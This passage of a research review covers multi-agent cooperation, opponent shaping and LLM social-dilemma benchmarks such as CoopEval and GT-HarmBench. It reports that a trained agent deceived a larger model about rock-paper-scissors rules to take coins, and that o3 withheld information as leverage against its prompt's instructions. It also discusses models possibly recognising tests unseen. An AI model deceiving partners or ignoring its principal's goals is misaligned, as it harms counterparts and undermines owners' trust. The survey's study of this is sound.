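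Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the approach to groups of five. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and the game starts with too much waste for any to grow. In *Harvest*, an apple's chance of growing back at each step is 5 per cent if three or more apples are left nearby, 0.5 per cent if one is, and zero if none are, so a patch stripped of apples stays bare until the game resets. In both games an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. Independent learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

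### Changing what the agents are rewarded for

Hughes and colleagues' remedy was to make agents dislike inequality, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people. In a group of N agents, agent i receives the reward:

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × (the total by which others are ahead of i) − β/(N − 1) × (the total by which i is ahead of others)

Here rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt. In the swap, an agent that defects against a cooperator finishes 3 ahead, so guilt cuts its payoff from 3 to 3 − 3β. If β is above one-third, this is less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation. But cooperating with a defector is still worse than defecting, so guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and cooperation is the better one. Envy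 alone makes the swap worse, because it lowers the payoff of a cheated cooperator and leaves the defector's payoff at 3. Envy can help only if agents can punish.

In games with many steps, rewards arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less. The results fit the analysis of the swap fairly well. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members clean, while envy brought no improvement. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could keep the orchard alive by fining the others when they overharvested, although the fines used up a huge share of the group's gains.

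When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared. The signal seems to work largely by punishing overuse when it happens, instead of hundreds of steps later when the apples run out. For platforms, this suggests that prompt feedback could help learners as much as a change in their values.

Guilty agents were easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to be guilty. The method also requires every agent to see what the others earn, which companies would rarely allow. An agent that reported its own rewards would have a reason to understate them.

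*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains agents with a reward for influencing each other. An agent's total reward is αe + βc, where e is the ordinary reward, c measures its influence, and α and β are weights. To calculate c, the method compares the other agent's action probabilities, given what the first agent did, with their average over the actions the first agent could have taken. Suppose the studio's agent would cooperate with probability 0.9 if the courier's agent cooperated and 0.1 if it defected, and the courier's agent does each half the time. The average is 0.5, so cooperating and defecting each shift the probability by 0.4 and earn the same bonus. The courier's agent is therefore rewarded as much for provoking defection as for encouraging cooperation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*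 (2026) notes more generally that the reward ignores whether the influence benefits anyone.

A more direct change is to reward an agent for its partner's payoff. If the courier's agent adds w times the studio's payoff to its own, the slope it follows in the swap changes from −1 to −1 + 2w, so it learns to cooperate whenever w is above one-half. With w = 1, both agents maximise the total payoff, which removes the dilemma.

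Hughes and colleagues object that a shared reward assumes away the problem they wanted to study, which is how cooperation can arise among individuals with their own interests. They add that in a large group, each agent's reward depends mostly on what others do, so it learns little about its own actions. Agents trained on a shared reward also adapt too closely to their training partners. A shared reward is still reasonable when one company runs all the agents, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, because there is only one set of interests. Between companies, the dilemma moves to the choice of what to train each agent to maximise. The courier company still wants its own payoff, and it will get 0 if it trains its agent to maximise the total while the studio doesn't. Guilt has a milder version of this weakness, since a guilty agent has no reason to keep cooperating with an agent it recognises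 as a defector. The learned contracts described earlier avoid the difficulty by leaving each agent's goals unchanged.

### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

An agent can also keep its selfish reward and change how it learns. Foerster and colleagues proposed *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), in which each agent takes into account that the other is learning too. An independent learner uses the update:

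θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA replaces it with:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂)

- θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine each agent's policy. In the repeated swap there are five for each agent, namely its probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round.
- V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected total payoffs.
- ∇V₂ is the direction in which the second agent would change θ₂ to raise its own payoff, and η is the size of that step. So θ₂ + η∇V₂ is the second agent's policy after it has learned once more.
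- The outer ∇ is the direction in which the first agent should change θ₁, including the effect of θ₁ on what the second agent is about to learn. The size of the first agent's step is α.

For small steps, this amounts to ordinary learning plus a correction. The correction is how much a change in the second agent's policy would affect the first agent's return, multiplied by how much the first agent can influence that change.

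In a single round of the swap, the correction is zero because the studio's agent expects a payoff of 1 − y + 2x and will lower y whatever the courier's agent does. Anticipating this doesn't help the courier's agent. In the repeated game, the courier's agent can influence what its partner learns. If it cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and b after its partner defects, the partner gains about 2δ(a − b) − 1 by cooperating once. Raising a and lowering b makes cooperation more attractive to the partner, which benefits the courier's agent. At the extreme, a = 1 and b = 0, which is tit for tat.

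Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned something close to that. Foerster and colleagues classed 81 per cent of their play as tit for tat, compared with 21 per cent for independent learners. The average payoffs, converted to those of the swap, show what each learning rule earned against the other, with the agent on the left first in each cell:

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
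| **Learns independently** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **Uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

A developer who cares only about its own agent's payoff should choose LOLA whatever the other developer does, and if both choose it, their agents cooperate. This puts the developers in a better position than a shared reward does. A more elaborate version, which assumes that the other agent also uses LOLA, scored only 1.83 against a LOLA agent, so the extra step didn't help.

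The *Coin Game* tests the method with neural networks. One agent is red and the other blue, and coins of both colours appear on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Independent learners took coins indiscriminately, while LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. If the two agents take equally many coins, that raises their combined score from zero to 0.6 points per coin, out of a possible 1. These agents could read each other's parameters. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60 per cent, which gives 0.2 points per coin on the same assumption.

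LOLA needs access to the other agent's parameters, which a competitor may be unwilling to share. It also assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) reports that earlier researchers called the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without being influenced itself. *COLA* tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor to LOLA, stable opponent shaping, which combines LOLA with a method that has stronger convergence guarantees.

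### Shaping as cooperation and as exploitation

Researchers call this family of methods *opponent shaping*. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate how the other players learn, but LOLA's results can be read as cooperation as well as manipulation. An independent learner gets 1.46 against a LOLA agent and 1.01 against another independent learner, so it benefits from being shaped, although the LOLA agent takes the larger share of the gain.

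Foerster and colleagues expected that someone would find a way to exploit LOLA in turn, unless LOLA was an equilibrium among learning rules. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) describes M-FOS, a method that exploits LOLA. M-FOS treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. It plays for a while, lets the partner update, chooses a new policy, and adds up its reward over the whole process. It can learn this by ordinary reinforcement learning, without access to the partner's internals and without assuming that the partner uses a particular learning rule.

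M-FOS began with tit for tat when it played the prisoner's dilemma against an independent learner. Once its partner cooperated reliably, it alternated between outright defection and a strategy close to the extortion that Press and Dyson described. It also extorted a partner that could see its next policy and compute the best response. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS earned more than the payoff of mutual cooperation against every opponent in the comparison, including LOLA. In the Coin Game, however, the same method led an independent learner to cooperate.

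M-FOS maximises its own reward in both cases, and the effect on its partner is incidental. The outcome seems to depend most on whether the partner can shape the agent's learning in return. Two LOLA agents share the gains equally, while a LOLA agent facing M-FOS does badly because M-FOS plans much further ahead. As with fixed extortion strategies, the risk on an open platform is greatest for owners whose agents keep learning by simple rules from whatever partners they meet.

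### Reinforcement learning on language models

LOLA's correction involves every pair of parameters, so the work grows with the square of the model's size. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a much cheaper approach. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent expected on average. Ordinary learning makes actions with a positive advantage more frequent. Advantage Alignment uses an adjusted figure instead:

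own advantage now + c × (own advantages in earlier rounds) × (partner's advantage now)

The middle term is a running total that gives more weight to recent rounds, and c sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, say c is 0.5 and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If earlier rounds went well for the agent and the total is 2, the adjusted figure is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, so the agent cooperates more often. If they went badly and the total is −2, the figure is −1 + 0.5 × (−2) × 2 = −3, so it cooperates less often. The agent learns to help partners who have been good for it, which in the repeated prisoner's dilemma produces a strategy close to tit for tat. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that with more than two agents, the method adds a separate adjustment for each of the others.

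Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, checked whether language models' human-like habits would protect them from the greedy play that reinforcement learning usually produces. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary reinforcement learning in three social dilemmas, and all of them ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the researchers had disguised the moves as A and B, the models started out fairly cooperative but stopped cooperating during training.

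In their most elaborate game, *Trust-and-Split*, two agents divide coins over several rounds. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The winning hand makes a coin worth 10 to its holder and the losing hand makes it worth 1, so the pair earns most if both report their hands honestly and leave the coins to the winner. Ordinary training produced agents that told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins anyway. Piche and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each figure is the average score per round of the agent on the left:

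| | Against ordinary training | Against shared reward | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Shared reward** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

The table can be read as a game between two developers, each choosing how to train its agent. The choice between ordinary training and a shared reward is a prisoner's dilemma, because ordinary training scores higher whichever method the other developer chooses. The choice between ordinary training and Advantage Alignment is a stag hunt, because each developer scores higher by matching the other's method. Advantage Alignment is the better choice for a developer that expects more than about 10 per cent of partners to use it, so a developer that adopted reciprocal training early would lose little. But results varied a lot around the averages, and Advantage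 Alignment produced greedy agents in two of the eight training runs.

A pair of Advantage Alignment agents achieved about 63 per cent of the gain that shared-reward agents achieved with each other. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, getting 44.9 to their partners' 37.1, so they had learned something closer to self-interest that responds to past play than to fairness.

Piche and colleagues also tested whether a new agent could learn to exploit a fixed one. An agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B steadily learned to exploit it. The agent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and so it should get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. The larger model ran with low reasoning effort, and a current frontier model might be harder to fool. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no way to do this and learned to cooperate.

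This may not carry over directly to markets. Training each agent requires the other's advantages, so competing companies would have to disclose them, although the finished agents don't need them. The games also had only two players. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed outputs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), presented as the first study of shaping with language-model agents, shows that such agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. Piche and colleagues note that agents in its repeated games could steer opponents into equilibria that left those opponents open to exploitation.

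### Cooperation from working out who the partner is

The methods so far have a built-in way to handle the other agent's learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, simplified this by giving agents long histories of play that contained traces of how their partners were learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, then asked whether agents need a built-in way to do this at all.

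Researchers trained small networks by ordinary methods in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs of the swap with 1 subtracted from each. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out during play. The learners came to cooperate with each other. When they met only other learners, or received a label identifying the partner at the start, they ended in mutual defection.

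Weis and colleagues explain the result by training agents in stages:

1. An agent that meets many different strategies learns to identify its partner within a game and adapt to it. This is *in-context learning*, because the agent's behaviour changes while its parameters stay the same.
2. Such an agent can be extorted. The researchers froze one and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to push it into unequal cooperation.
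3. They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each made cooperation profitable for the other, and both moved towards full cooperation.

In the third step, both agents learn to cooperate more because each can raise its own score by cooperating with the extortioner it faces. Populations of fixed extortioners, which don't learn, tend to end in mutual defection.

The result held for both learning algorithms in the mixed population, over ten runs each. The staged experiment was less reliable, because with the more standard algorithm, pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation but some later fell back into defection. These results all come from one two-player game and very small networks. The fixed length of 100 rounds didn't undo cooperation, although backward induction predicts that it would. Weis and colleagues attribute this to the networks' small size. Stronger agents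 might learn to count the rounds and defect.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the finding could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. Piche and colleagues' models were greedy, but they trained only against copies of themselves. Weis and colleagues' agents also defected under similar conditions, so the greedy models are not clear evidence against the suggestion. Adding older copies as partners made a difference only when Advantage Alignment was also used, so a pool of partners would probably need more variety than one model's past versions provide.

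The labels in this experiment either fully revealed a partner's fixed strategy or identified the partner only as a learner. Unlike a reputation record, they gave an agent no reason to behave well, so their effect does not necessarily mean that platforms should hide who their agents are. A standard that required agents to disclose only what type of system they are could have the same weakness and still remove the need to reciprocate to find out what a partner is.

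### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may have learned habits that work only with those partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a set of tests for this problem. Researchers train a population of agents in a game world by any method, then place some of them, the *focal population*, in the same world with unfamiliar agents that were trained separately. The focal agents get no further training during the test.

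The original suite had about 85 such scenarios. Its makers concluded that success seems to require understanding trust, generosity and forgiveness, but also stubbornness and deception. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the approach and described its purpose as measuring generalisation, as other machine learning researchers do when they test a system on data it hasn't seen.

A later contest used the suite to rank entries. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that an entry's score was the average return of its focal agents, scaled so that 0 matched the worst baseline and 1 the best. The strangers' returns didn't count, so in a world that rewards exploitation, a population that cheated every stranger could outscore one that cooperated with them. The paper instead uses the contest's results to build separate profiles of the abilities that cooperation needs. Such a profile, or a simple record of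 how the strangers fared, would be more useful than the ranking to a platform choosing which agents to admit.

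## How language-model agents behave, with and without mechanisms

A language model can attempt any game that someone describes to it, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually learns one game world at a time. Researchers can therefore put the same language model into many dilemmas and change the rules. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, posed social dilemmas in words. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and the games fixed and changed only the mechanism, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

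### The same models under different rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested six configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on low reasoning settings; Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning; the older GPT-4o; and Qwen3-30B, the cheapest of the group. Each model played every other model and itself in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, and a pricing game in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other.

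The fourth is a trust game. An investor has already put $1 into a business and decides whether to add $4 more. The business quadruples whatever it receives. Its owner decides whether to share the returns equally, without seeing what the investor chose. If the investor adds the $4, the owner can either share the returns, which gives each of them $10, or keep all $20 and leave the investor with nothing. The owner does better by keeping the returns whether or not the investor adds the $4, so an investor who expects this keeps the $4.

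Each agent was prompted to maximise its own total points. The prompts labelled the moves A0 and A1 and never named the game. Agents answered with percentages, such as 70 per cent for A0, and the software drew a move using those odds. In repeated play, agents saw the last three rounds and were told that another round would follow with probability 0.8. This exceeds the minimum probability (δ) at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation between two or three regular partners, which is 0.25 in the pricing game, 0.625 in the trust game and 0.5 in the other two. For mediation and contracts, each agent drafted a proposal and voted for every draft it approved of, and the agents then played under the winning draft.

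The models made more than 50,000 decisions. The table converts their average payoffs to a scale on which 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 the result when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Pricing | Trust | All four | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
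| Reputation: partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not measured |
| Reputation: also the records of past partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time in every game. Only GPT-4o cooperated much, in about half its decisions overall but only about a fifth of those in the public goods game. With a mechanism, the same models recovered between 23 and 80 per cent of the gain from full cooperation, depending on the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues had not expected the mechanisms to differ so much, because the same theorem covers them all.

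The scores measure slightly different things in each game. In the pricing game, the sellers' average payoff equals the lower of their two prices, so one undercutter can sharply lower the score for both. In the trust game, the players' payoffs add up to $20 whenever the investor adds the money, even if the owner keeps all of it. The trust column therefore shows how often investors took the risk, but it doesn't directly measure how often owners repaid them.

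Averages can also hide differences in how much each agent gained. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138 across the four games, more than it would have earned if every agent had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have kept if every agent had defected. That figure varied widely between repeats, but it shows that an agent can sign a contract that leaves it worse off. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

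### Why records of past behaviour helped least

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs. With a mediator, the agent's last decision is simply whether to delegate. With a reputation record, the agent has to read a history, predict behaviour from it and decide how to respond. In the reputation games, 58 per cent of the models' written explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others intended, far more than under any other mechanism.

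The models' choices fit this explanation. In the first round, before any agent had a record, all except the two Gemini configurations defected between 50 and 100 per cent of the time in the public goods and pricing games. Later partners therefore saw records full of defections, and they defected against such agents in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. Surprisingly, the models cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, a response that gives agents little reason to build a good record.

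Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, where nobody gains by cheating a cooperative partner. The agents averaged 3.67 points out of 5 without a mechanism and 4.96 when they could see a partner's record. So the models can use a record to find partners for a joint project. They have trouble when they must also use it to deter cheating, which requires telling a justified refusal to cooperate from an unprovoked one. The agents had no shared rule for this, and Tewolde thinks that may explain part of the poor result. A reputation system with such a rule might do much better, so he presents the ranking as a comparison of particular implementations rather than whole families of mechanism.

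Mediation and contracts had a different advantage, because one competent agent could solve the problem for everyone. In most games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as holding back, whatever the others did. The weaker models' mistakes mattered more under mediation, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator.

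### What happens when users switch models

The average scores assume that all six configurations are equally common. In a real market, users would probably switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of how successful strategies spread. Each configuration starts with one-sixth of the population, and the simulation runs for 1,000 steps. At each step, it multiplies each configuration's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), using the payoff that configuration earns against the current population, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If one configuration earns half a point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 5 per cent per step, or almost 150-fold if the lead lasts for 100 steps.

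Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. The score rose almost to 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts. Models that defected against reciprocators or failed to delegate earned less and lost users, so the remaining agents met better partners. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.243 in the mixed population, while Claude and both Gemini configurations scored above 0.85.

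This is the best experimental support for premise 3, that real AI agents find cooperation and keep to it when it benefits them. But the simulation only changes the population shares of six models that don't learn, and no developer adds a new model built to exploit the survivors. It also starts with equal shares, but reciprocators can die out if they start below a certain share. In the pricing game, selection pushed the sellers to the maximum price of $5, at their customers' expense.

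### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents help each other when, unlike in a social dilemma, they have no selfish reason to defect. Ten copies of one model act as employees of a company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Asking and sending are free, and the sender keeps its own copy. An agent earns money only for tasks it submits, so sending information doesn't affect its own earnings. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

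A simple program that always asks, answers and submits completes 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues treat this as the ceiling. To separate unwillingness from inability, they automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software sent all the requests and the agents decided only whether to answer them and when to submit. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right things and submit their work. The researchers also tried two remedies. One was an explicit protocol: request what you need, send what others request, submit at once. The other was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling:

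| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Answers automated | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
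| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It did nearly everything right when the software answered its requests, but very little when other copies of o3 had to answer them. About 39 per cent of its private notes contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One note called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although the setting had no market and nothing to bargain for. The small bonus almost tripled o3's output.

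The test is harder to interpret for the other models. o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the software took over the requests, which Yadav and colleagues read as withholding. But only 0.1 per cent of its notes mention withholding, and it still answered 77 per cent of requests. It also left about two-fifths of its completable tasks unsubmitted, compared with 5 per cent when it worked unaided, so the many automatic requests may simply have confused it. The remedies don't clearly separate unwillingness from lack of skill either. The protocol tells agents both to send information and how to organise their work, so a model that improves under it could have lacked either.

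Yadav and colleagues also hid the other agents' earnings, public messages and the agents' own past notes. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49 per cent and o3-mini's by 29 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent. Some models may start competing when they can see what others earn, which would fit the worry about relative gains, while other models seem to use the same information to coordinate.

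These results are encouraging for a platform. Several models neglected to cooperate, despite clear instructions, when cooperating neither harmed nor benefited them, but a reward worth a tenth of a task corrected much of this. Premise 3 only requires agents to cooperate when they benefit from it, and o3 cooperated much more once it received this small reward, though it still reached only half the ceiling.

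### Why other studies find more cooperation

Some experiments find far more cooperation than CoopEval does. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves, and on average they chose the option with the best combined result in 61 per cent of cases.

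Three of the newer models in CoopEval also appear here. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 18 per cent, whereas all three nearly always defected in CoopEval's one-shot version. The games have the same structure, so the difference must come from how the researchers presented them. CoopEval lists points and tells the agent to maximise its own, while the scenarios describe arms races and accidents in words.

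An earlier version of GT-HarmBench tested part of this explanation. When the prompts described the game in numbers, models reached the best combined result about 4 per cent less often and a Nash equilibrium about 6 per cent more often. These effects are small compared with the gap between the two studies. The instruction to maximise one's own points, or the moral weight of the stories, probably matters more.

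GT-HarmBench's high scores are also weaker evidence for premise 3 than they appear to be. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, but it was playing against itself, so its partner was just as likely to cooperate. The premise concerns agents that cooperate because they benefit from it and stop when a partner cheats. An agent that always cooperates in a one-shot dilemma would lose to a defector, and selection would remove it as it removed GPT-4o. The stag hunt scenarios are more informative because cooperation there can be in each player's interest without any mechanism. GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 31 per cent of them, and it also had trouble with the stag hunt in CoopEval.

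Repetition accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues asked models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in advance, then turned these into code. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) reran the study with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles, and the strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. A simulation then started with twelve agents, four of each attitude, and repeatedly replaced one agent with a copy of another, favouring high scorers, until only one attitude was left.

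If scores had made no difference, each attitude would have won a third of the time. Aggressive agents won in only 2 to 27 per cent of runs, and cooperative agents won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Both studies call this a cooperative bias, which is slightly misleading because the researchers had asked for cooperative strategies. The result shows that the models' cooperative programs usually beat their aggressive ones over a long match, much as Axelrod's tournaments would suggest. The neutral strategies are better evidence of how the models behave when they are not asked to cooperate. With the standard prompt, these strategies cooperated with each other between 88 and 100 per cent of the time.

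The advantage was fragile. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong by accident, aggressive agents won in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with the 67 per cent expected from their starting numbers alone.

CoopEval shows the effect of repetition most directly because it changes little else. The same models went from 0.10 to 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma when they could meet again. Near-total defection in one round is therefore compatible with widespread cooperation over many, and game theory roughly predicts both for agents that pursue their own score.

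Instructions also affect how agents behave. Piatti and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource that overuse can destroy. According to Yadav and colleagues, prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made their use of the resource more sustainable. This approach helps only an operator who writes every agent's prompt.

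The evidence is mixed on whether newer models cooperate less than older ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, is the only model in CoopEval that cooperates without a mechanism, which suggests that newer models are more selfish in single rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar found that in repeated games, newer models kept the cooperative tendency of older ones. But he also reports that Willis and colleagues, who scaled their method up to hundreds of agents in 2026, found that newer models made the outcome for the group worse. These two studies differ in population size and in how strategies spread, and nobody has yet established which difference explains the conflicting results.

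A model's maker doesn't reliably predict how cooperative it will be either. Zúñiga Bolívar found the most aggressive outcomes with a Gemini model and the most cooperative with one from OpenAI. In an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which used a game where agents give to one another, Claude cooperated most and OpenAI's model least. In CoopEval, the Gemini configurations earned the most under mediation and contracts, largely by cooperating.

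### Whether stronger reasoning lowers cooperation

Several researchers have suggested that models become less cooperative as they get better at reasoning. Tewolde cites Li and Shirado (2025), who observed that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public goods games. If this trend held everywhere, cooperation mechanisms would have to work with models that are less and less inclined to cooperate.

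CoopEval supports only part of this. Gemini 3 Flash defected in single rounds whether its reasoning was on or off, and so did Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which spreads the habit of defecting to models that don't reason at length. Reasoning also made little difference once there was a mechanism. Under mediation, Gemini scored 0.868 with reasoning and 0.853 without it. Under repetition, it scored 0.627 with reasoning and 0.650 without it.

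Evidence on whether more capable models cooperate more is also mixed. In GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Anthropic's larger model cooperated more than its smaller one (98 per cent against 75), while Google's larger model cooperated less than its smaller one (9 per cent against 18). Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its group's output, but with only eight models they could have missed a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Their most striking contrast is between o3 and o3-mini, which are both reasoning models, so it can't show what effect reasoning itself has.

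A simpler account fits most of these results. Better reasoning helps a model find the action that serves the goal in its prompt, which is to defect in a one-shot dilemma with instructions to maximise points and to cooperate under a well-designed contract. GPT-4o appears to have been worse at finding that action, since it cooperated most when there was no mechanism and earned the least under mediation and contracts, where cooperating would have earned it more. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, a prompt style that had models criticise and rewrite their own strategies made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much better at the aggressive strategies it was told to write, and their share of wins rose from 2 to 23 per cent.

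On this account, stronger reasoning makes mechanisms both more necessary and more effective. The main exception is o3, which bargained even though its prompt told it to maximise the group's revenue. A platform therefore cannot assume that a capable agent will pursue the goal its owner gives it.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

The prisoner's dilemma is among the most discussed games, so a model may be reproducing text about tit for tat from its training data. Hiding the game's name doesn't rule this out, because the payoffs are recognisable. Zúñiga Bolívar's third style of prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and aggressive strategies then won more often for all four models. Their share of wins rose from 2 to 5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2 to 24 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperative strategies still won most often for every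 model. Familiarity with the game seems to strengthen cooperation without fully explaining it, so agents in a real market, where deals don't resemble a textbook, may cooperate somewhat less than these scores suggest.

The games are also much simpler than a market. Every agent knows all the payoffs, including its partner's, which removes the private information that Fearon considered a main cause of conflict. The software carries out every contract at no cost, and no mediator cheats. In GT-HarmBench, the best intervention, again mediation, improved results by up to 31 per cent, but in the earlier version the interventions were text added to the prompt, so a model told of a binding agreement had no way to test whether it was binding. These studies therefore support premise 3 assuming that premise 4, which covers adoption and enforcement, already holds.

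Much of the interpretation relies on the models' own explanations of their decisions. In CoopEval, GPT-5.2 sorted these explanations, including its own, into 15 categories, and self-interest and equilibrium play were among the most common. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand why cooperation pays. The models' behaviour gives some reason to doubt this, because models that weighed future gains should cooperate more when the game is likely to last longer (a higher δ). In the prisoner's dilemma with a simple reputation record, they cooperated less, with the score falling from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9. With regular partners, changing δ made little difference. The models may have learned that repeated games call for cooperation without calculating whether a particular one does. That would work on most platforms but could fail in the unusual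 cases where the calculation matters.

It is similarly uncertain whether the models knew they were being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the reasoning of ten models for signs of this, and it found them in only 0.34 per cent of samples. The search would have missed a model that recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

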